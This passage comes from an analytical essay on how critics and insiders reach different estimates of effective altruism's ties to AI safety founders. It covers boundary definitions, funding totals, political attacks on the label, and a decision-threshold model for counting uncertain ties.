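The records are too sparse to support firm conclusions from the last two rows. Hendrycks, who reportedly denied being an effective altruist, is the only one of the six founders with a recorded answer on self-identification. If the other five all called themselves effective altruists, the share would rise from 0 to 83 per cent. For funding, the Center for AI Safety is the only organisation with an entry. VentureBeat reported support for it in 2023, and *Field Building Analysis*, a reference page with rough figures, lists $8.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2024. The 17 per cent figure is not a finding about who funds these groups, because a search of Coefficient Giving's published grants and the organisations'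 own accounts would probably fill in several of the other funding entries.

The borderline entries depend on which institutions count as part of EA. Rice's site connects Barnes with the Center for Human-Compatible AI and with a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. The effective altruism movement claims some credit for the first on its website, but both are university centres with many staff who have no tie to the movement. METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano started, so the analyst would have to classify that nonprofit too. Besiroglu's entry depends on his tie to the Future of Humanity Institute, which is as ambiguous as Miles Brundage's. If both borderline cases count, the share in the last column rises from 17 to 50 per cent.

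Steinhardt's entry is better supported, because AI Watch connects him directly with Open Philanthropy and its data end before Transluce started. For most people, the order of events is harder to establish. About 73 per cent of the positions on AI Watch have no end date, which could mean that the person still held the job or that nobody recorded its end.

If analysts counted only ties from before the founding, Apollo would no longer be a "yes". In *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), Hobbhahn argued that the field had more talented people than jobs for them, and admitted to being biased because "I recently started an AI safety org". The post is evidence that he took part in EA Forum discussion after starting Apollo. He advised would-be founders to also consider "non-EA funders" and venture capital, which suggests that he saw EA money as their usual starting point. His advice is useful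 background on the field, but it isn't evidence that Apollo took EA money.

Combining the columns gives an even wider range. If the rule requires at least one clear "yes", three of the six organisations qualify (50 per cent), or five (83 per cent) if the two borderline cases count. If it requires two, only the Center for AI Safety qualifies (17 per cent). It is also the only organisation in the table whose founder is on record as rejecting the label.

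None of these percentages estimates the share for the whole field, because the six organisations were chosen deliberately as well-known and varied cases. Five of them appear on both the forum writer's list and the AISafety.com map. Haize Labs is on neither, so an analyst who sampled from those lists could not have drawn it. Even if someone had picked the six at random and found three linked, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share would run from about 12 to 88 per cent.

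There appears to be no published count of EA-linked founders across AI safety. Wang traces the ties of particular people and organisations rather than estimating a share, and surveys of alignment researchers have not separated out founders. The "2/7" on Longterm Wiki is a count of founders at one company. The forum writer's lists come closest to a usable sampling frame, with a founding year and a staff estimate for each entry. They do not name the founders, so calculating a share from them would first require finding out who started each organisation.

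## Why critics and insiders reach different tallies

Researchers who study social networks often have to decide who belongs to a group that keeps no membership list. *The Boundary Specification Problem in Network Analysis* (Laumann, Marsden and Prensky, 1983) distinguishes two ways of deciding. A realist boundary follows the members' own sense of who belongs, while a nominalist boundary follows the analyst's purpose and so can include people who have never thought of themselves as a group. For example, an epidemiologist tracing an outbreak might treat everyone who rode the same bus as a network.

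*On Network Theory*, a later paper on the field's basic concepts, attributes some of the confusion about what a network is to these two perspectives. The same confusion affects arguments about effective altruism (EA) and AI safety. Insiders mostly draw realist boundaries, asking who identifies with the movement and shares its aims. Critics mostly draw nominalist ones, because they want to know who influences AI policy or who pays for warnings about extinction. People can do either without feeling that they belong to anything. There are exceptions on both sides. For example, the 2025 post pressing Anthropic to admit its ties appeared on the movement's own forum.

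Marin and Wellman (2011) describe three approaches that Laumann and colleagues identified. An analyst can include people who hold certain positions, people who took part in certain events, or people connected to someone already on the list. For AI safety founders, the positions would be jobs at EA organisations and the events would be EA Global conferences. Using connections is the riskiest approach, because every new name brings more connections and the analyst has to choose where to stop. Critics rely on connections more than insiders do, and that alone would give them longer lists.

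### Critics who follow the money

*Publications*, by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, lists several of her guides to what she calls the "AI existential risk" ecosystem, including an article on how EA funded it with half a billion dollars. She judges links to EA mainly by funding. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* (2025), she holds Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried responsible for the spread of hundreds of organisations. She wants reporters who quote a warning about AI to find out who is giving it, what ideas shaped it and who funds the work.

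She has little reason to separate effective altruists from rationalists for that purpose, and she writes that the borders between them are so blurry that "they merge all the time". The distinction is necessary when asking whether EA in particular founded the field, because Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute is older than EA.

A single decision can change her totals a great deal. In a post on X, copied in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, she wrote that the $500 million was closer to $1.1 billion once she included a $665 million gift to the Future of Life Institute, which makes up more than half of the new total. The institute had endorsed the Centre for Effective Altruism's definition, so there is a case for including the gift. But anyone who uses the total to measure EA's spending on AI safety would need to know why the donor gave the money and how much of it the institute has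 spent on AI.

Critics and insiders sometimes work from the same list. A commenter on *Map of AI Safety v2*, which announced a new version of the AISafety.com map, pointed out that a post in Weiss-Blatt's newsletter had used the map the day before. Insiders made the map, but it has included companies such as DeepSeek, so a reader who treated every entry as part of one movement would overcount.

In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, Weiss-Blatt relies instead on what members told each other. She draws on a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman, which separates a "public-facing" EA concerned with global poverty from a "core" EA concerned with AI and other threats to humanity's survival. In 2011, a forum user whom Weiss-Blatt describes as a movement leader recommended that a new careers organisation talk about "lives saved" in public and let "hardcore members hear about x-risk" (existential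 risk). Weiss-Blatt concludes that EA's founders planned to mislead recruits from the start.

The 2011 advice is good evidence that at least one influential person wanted to recruit this way. Her other quotations are more mixed. Yudkowsky called existential risk "the actual plot", but he was a rationalist with his own institute and did not found EA. William MacAskill wrote in 2012 that new members hear the arguments about existential risk and "often are convinced", which is as consistent with open persuasion as with a trick.

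Whether she is right affects how an analyst should treat early members. If the leaders wrote about poverty only to recruit people, Dario Amodei's pledge, made around 2010, was a first step towards a cause the leaders already had in mind. If they meant what they wrote, his pledge is weak evidence of why he later worked on AI.

Weiss-Blatt also reproduces a 2018 scheme in which the Centre for Effective Altruism divided the community into six levels: audience, followers, participants, contributors, core and leadership. A critic could count everyone except the audience as effective altruists, while an insider could count only the core and leadership.

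*The $43 Billion Machine*, by the conservative group Bull Moose Project, draws a much wider boundary, treating EA donors and Anthropic's co-founders, board members, investors and employees as one network. By the group's count, this network has given away $5.9 billion so far. The other $37.8 billion, 86 per cent of the total, has been promised but not given, and includes pledges that Anthropic's founders can still revoke. Coefficient Giving supplied $3.9 billion of the money already given. That is nearly everything it has granted to all causes, so the $3.9 billion must include grants for malaria and other work unrelated to AI.

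The group also counts $611 million in political donations, 99.8 per cent of which went to Democrats. Moskovitz gave $135 million of that, or 22 per cent. Whether the rest belongs in the tally depends on who else is in the network. The group includes Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, neither of whom is well known as an effective altruist.

### Critics who follow the ideas

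In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Émile Torres (2026) calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and says Dario Amodei was among the very first effective altruists. Amodei's early pledge supports the claim about him. But one founder's history is weak evidence about a company with six other founders, and the backgrounds of its early staff and trustees would have been better evidence. Torres is mainly worried that Anthropic's stock market listing will send billions of dollars to the movement. A reader would need to know where Anthropic's staff now plan to give to judge whether that is likely.

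In *EA Safety*, the blogger Venkatesh Rao (2026) openly sets his own boundary. His "EA formation" includes EA in the narrow sense, philanthropy, rationalism, AI safety and parts of the AI industry. He thinks arguments about membership "rapidly become scholastic". He asks instead whether a shared set of ideas and methods has shaped someone, and whether that person acts on them. Rao has many friends in this world but believes its power needs checking, and people can have that power without using the EA label.

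Rao's test could identify founders whom every test based on records would miss, such as one who read the EA Forum for years without opening an account. But it is very hard to apply. Dan Hendrycks reportedly had early contact with EA, and he later attacked utilitarianism, so one coder might decide that EA shaped him and another that he had broken with it.

Some insiders also use influence as a test. According to Freethink, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in November 2024 that at least four-fifths of the leaders of five large AI companies had been "heavily influenced by ideas from LessWrong". His examples included Elon Musk, who he thought had clearly read a lot of the site. Habryka was claiming influence for a rationalist website, but a critic who treats rationalists and effective altruists as one community could cite the same passage as evidence of EA influence.

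Academics have also grouped people by shared ideas. Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues argue in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that communities interested in EA, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. An abstract on the website of Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where Ahmed worked, lists the four activities they studied: online community-building through forums and careers advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

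The paper opens with an imaginary student who joins a university group, reads about the dangers of AI, takes a job at a tech company and follows the community's forums in her spare time. She never calls herself an effective altruist, and the story mentions no pledge or grant. Ahmed and her colleagues would still place her in the community, because it shaped her career and how she thinks about AI.

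That boundary suits a study of how ideas spread, but it is less useful for counting founders because the researchers looked at activities in which the community was already prominent. Someone who started a safety organisation after a career in government and never used the forums would be easy to miss. The paper's description of the community is compatible with almost any percentage of EA-linked founders. The paper also leaves parallel communities, such as AI ethics, largely unexamined, so it cannot show what share of all work on AI's harms this community does.

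In the podcast episode *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed argues that the community sustains itself by reproducing its own sense of urgency, and that much of this urgency comes from American hostility towards China. Her claim about China is somewhat at odds with events in 2025 and 2026, when American officials accused effective altruists of helping China by slowing AI down.

### The label in politics

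In November 2025, President Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" financed by EA billionaires. In *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Eva Roytburg (2025) reports that Sacks relied on Weiss-Blatt's research, including her estimate that a small circle of donors had spent more than $1 billion. He also cited polling in which 83 per cent of respondents in China and 39 per cent in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

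The polling doesn't show that the money changed anyone's mind, because the two countries differ in much more than EA grants. The history of the spending also weakens Sacks's argument. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that for a decade, donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and that videos for the general public were a change of strategy. The campaign group ControlAI sponsored an episode of the science programme SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. Such videos might change public opinion, but grants to think tanks are a less obvious explanation for what ordinary Americans believed in 2025.

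Open Philanthropy replied that leaders "across the political spectrum" saw unprecedented risks in AI. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that most people feared cheating, bias and lost jobs, which were not the billionaires' main concerns. His objection was fair at the time, but by September 2026 the *Politico* poll had also found widespread fear for humanity's survival, though neither poll shows where the fear came from.

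Pentagon officials attacked effective altruism that month without offering a map of donors. Forlini reported that a Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, called the ideology "dangerous". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of its "sanctimonious rhetoric". Hegseth was already in a dispute with Anthropic. Bull Moose Project notes that he had designated the company a risk to the military's supply chain and that it had sued the president.

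The officials did not say how to tell who is an effective altruist. They had little need to, because they were attacking a policy, and an unpopular label can damage a policy even if it doesn't fit the policy's supporters.

Even an accurate label wouldn't settle the policy question, but ties matter when people present themselves as independent witnesses. Weiss-Blatt complained that "x-risk" effective altruists had funded, phrased and analysed a well-known survey about AI. That is a good reason to examine the survey's questions, but it doesn't show that other researchers would have got different answers.

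The same label can also support opposite complaints. Sacks accused effective altruists of turning the public against the AI industry. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Connor Williams, 2026) argues that effective altruists have become too entangled with AI companies to stop them, and too willing to let AI take charge of the future. Williams wants humanists to take the lead instead. To make these complaints, Sacks has to count the campaigners as effective altruists, and Williams has to count people with ties to the companies. EA has ties to both groups, so each writer can find real examples.

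### Insiders who see a separate movement

Abi Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, replies that people are judging EA by a loud minority, the wing of AI safety that thinks AI is more than 50 per cent likely to wipe out humanity. Olvera, who has attended EA events since 2017, writes that this wing does not speak for most of AI safety or for the rest of EA. AI safety now has its own training programmes, and many people join because they care about AI, not because of EA. Olvera argues that AI safety is in practice becoming a separate movement.

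Much of this is based on Olvera's own acquaintances, but the field's growth makes it plausible. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to the MATS training programme grew about twentyfold in three years, and many of those applicants may have had no connection to EA. The argument is weaker for founders, because the people who started the older organisations entered a much smaller field. Many of those organisations could have come out of EA even if the field has since grown beyond it.

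Olvera also defines EA more broadly when counting its successes than when counting its embarrassments. He or she credits the movement with paying for the final trial of a cheap malaria vaccine and with being the first big funder of the campaign to build more housing in America. Coefficient Giving made those grants, and few housing campaigners would call themselves effective altruists. If a grant from Coefficient Giving makes a housing campaign part of EA's record, a grant to an AI safety group whose views Olvera dislikes should count too.

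Other people close to the movement think the link remains strong. According to the same article in Transformer, a publication whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, EA is a small part of global health work but "dominates the AI safety ecosystem". One of the article's examples is METR, which hired people who had worked at Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours. METR grew out of Paul Christiano's nonprofit, and he is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving.

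A critic could have compiled that list, which Transformer uses to argue that a small, closely connected community escapes outside scrutiny. It is reasonable to use hiring and marriage records this way, but they are poor evidence of why Beth Barnes founded METR, since she could have hired people from EA organisations simply because they had relevant experience.

### What each side gains

Insiders who drop the effective altruism label can protect their policies as well as their careers. A law on AI testing is easier to defend as a concern of voters and scientists than as the project of a movement that the defense secretary has attacked. *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026), a hostile essay in Pirate Wires, attributes the avoidance of the label to scandal, chiefly the fall of Bankman-Fried. There are less self-interested explanations for why people call themselves "EA-adjacent", but insiders do have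 an incentive to understate their ties.

That incentive can reverse when the tie is a source of pride. Pirate Wires (2026) warned in August that well over $100 billion in pledged equity could become available when the big AI companies went public, and treated it as money for EA. A writer on the EA Forum welcomed possible donations from Anthropic's staff, arguing that many of them had taken the Giving What We Can pledge before they focused on AI and held values close to the movement's. Both widened EA's boundary to include the donors, though they disagreed about whether the money was good news.

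Critics have incentives too. Weiss-Blatt has a book on the way, Torres asks readers for paid subscriptions, and a hidden network makes a better story than a scattered field. Sacks wants light regulation of AI. These incentives don't make their facts wrong, but they suggest that any mistakes are likely to overstate the links to effective altruism.

Statements that go against a writer's interest deserve extra weight. Transformer described its own funder's community as insular, though it had an obvious reason not to. On the other side, Weiss-Blatt has pointed out that many professors who sign open letters about AI are not worried about extinction, even though counting them would have made the network look larger.

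### Which mistake is worse

Critics mostly worry about missing a tie, because a donor may then shape a law without the public knowing. Insiders mostly worry about wrongly labelling a founder, who can lose credibility with a government or be named alongside Bankman-Fried in the press. The two groups can therefore reach different tallies even when they agree on the definition and the evidence.

Suppose *p* is the probability that a founder has a real tie, *M* is the cost of missing it and *W* is the cost of wrongly reporting one. Counting the founder as linked is the better choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*, which means when:

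*p* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *M*)

A critic who thinks a missed tie is four times as bad as a wrongful one should count anyone above 20 per cent. An insider who thinks the opposite should wait for 80 per cent. In a hypothetical field of 100 founders, they would report very different numbers:

| Probability of a real tie | Founders | Expected number with a tie | Critic counts | Insider counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
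| 90% | 20 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| 50% | 30 | 15 | 30 | 0 |
| 30% | 20 | 6 | 20 | 0 |
| 10% | 30 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **42** | **70** | **20** |

Each threshold is sensible for deciding whether to investigate a person or print a name, but neither gives a good estimate of the share of people linked to EA. An analyst estimating that share should add up the probabilities, which gives 42 per cent here, without weighing the harm a mistake would cause. The *Stanford Review* linked Steven Adler to EA through a blogging programme. That link might have justified asking him more questions, but it would add very little to the total.

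### What more data could settle

An analyst can separate disputes about evidence from disputes about meaning by imagining that critics and insiders both have complete and accurate records, including private messages and honest answers from every founder. Some disagreements would end, and the rest would be about what "linked" should mean.

| Dispute | Would complete records settle it? |
|---|---|
| Do most newcomers to AI safety arrive through EA? | Yes, once both sides agree on what counts as arriving through it |
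| Did EA's early leaders use poverty charities to recruit people for AI work? | Mostly, since private messages would reveal their plans |
| Did donors and campaigners coordinate? | Mostly, for the same reason |
| Do rationalists count as part of EA? | No |
| Does EA's influence on a founder count if she rejects its philosophy? | No |
| Does a founder who has left EA still count? | No, but a date would make each side's answer clear |

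MATS and similar programmes could answer the first of these questions fairly cheaply by surveying applicants about how they became interested in AI safety and whether they had any earlier contact with EA. The responses would test Olvera's claim about newcomers, but founders would need a separate survey.

Sacks's claim that donors bought public distrust needs different evidence, because founders' biographies cannot show why voters changed their minds. Researchers could show a campaign's videos to a randomly chosen group and compare its views with those of people who had not seen them. They would then need to estimate how many Americans had watched similar material before the polls that Sacks cited.

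Whether Anthropic is an EA organisation is partly a question of fact and partly one of definition. Records could show how many of its staff identify with the movement and where its founders' money eventually goes. Torres and the Anthropic employee who defended the company on the forum might accept all these figures and still disagree about how much influence makes a company part of EA.
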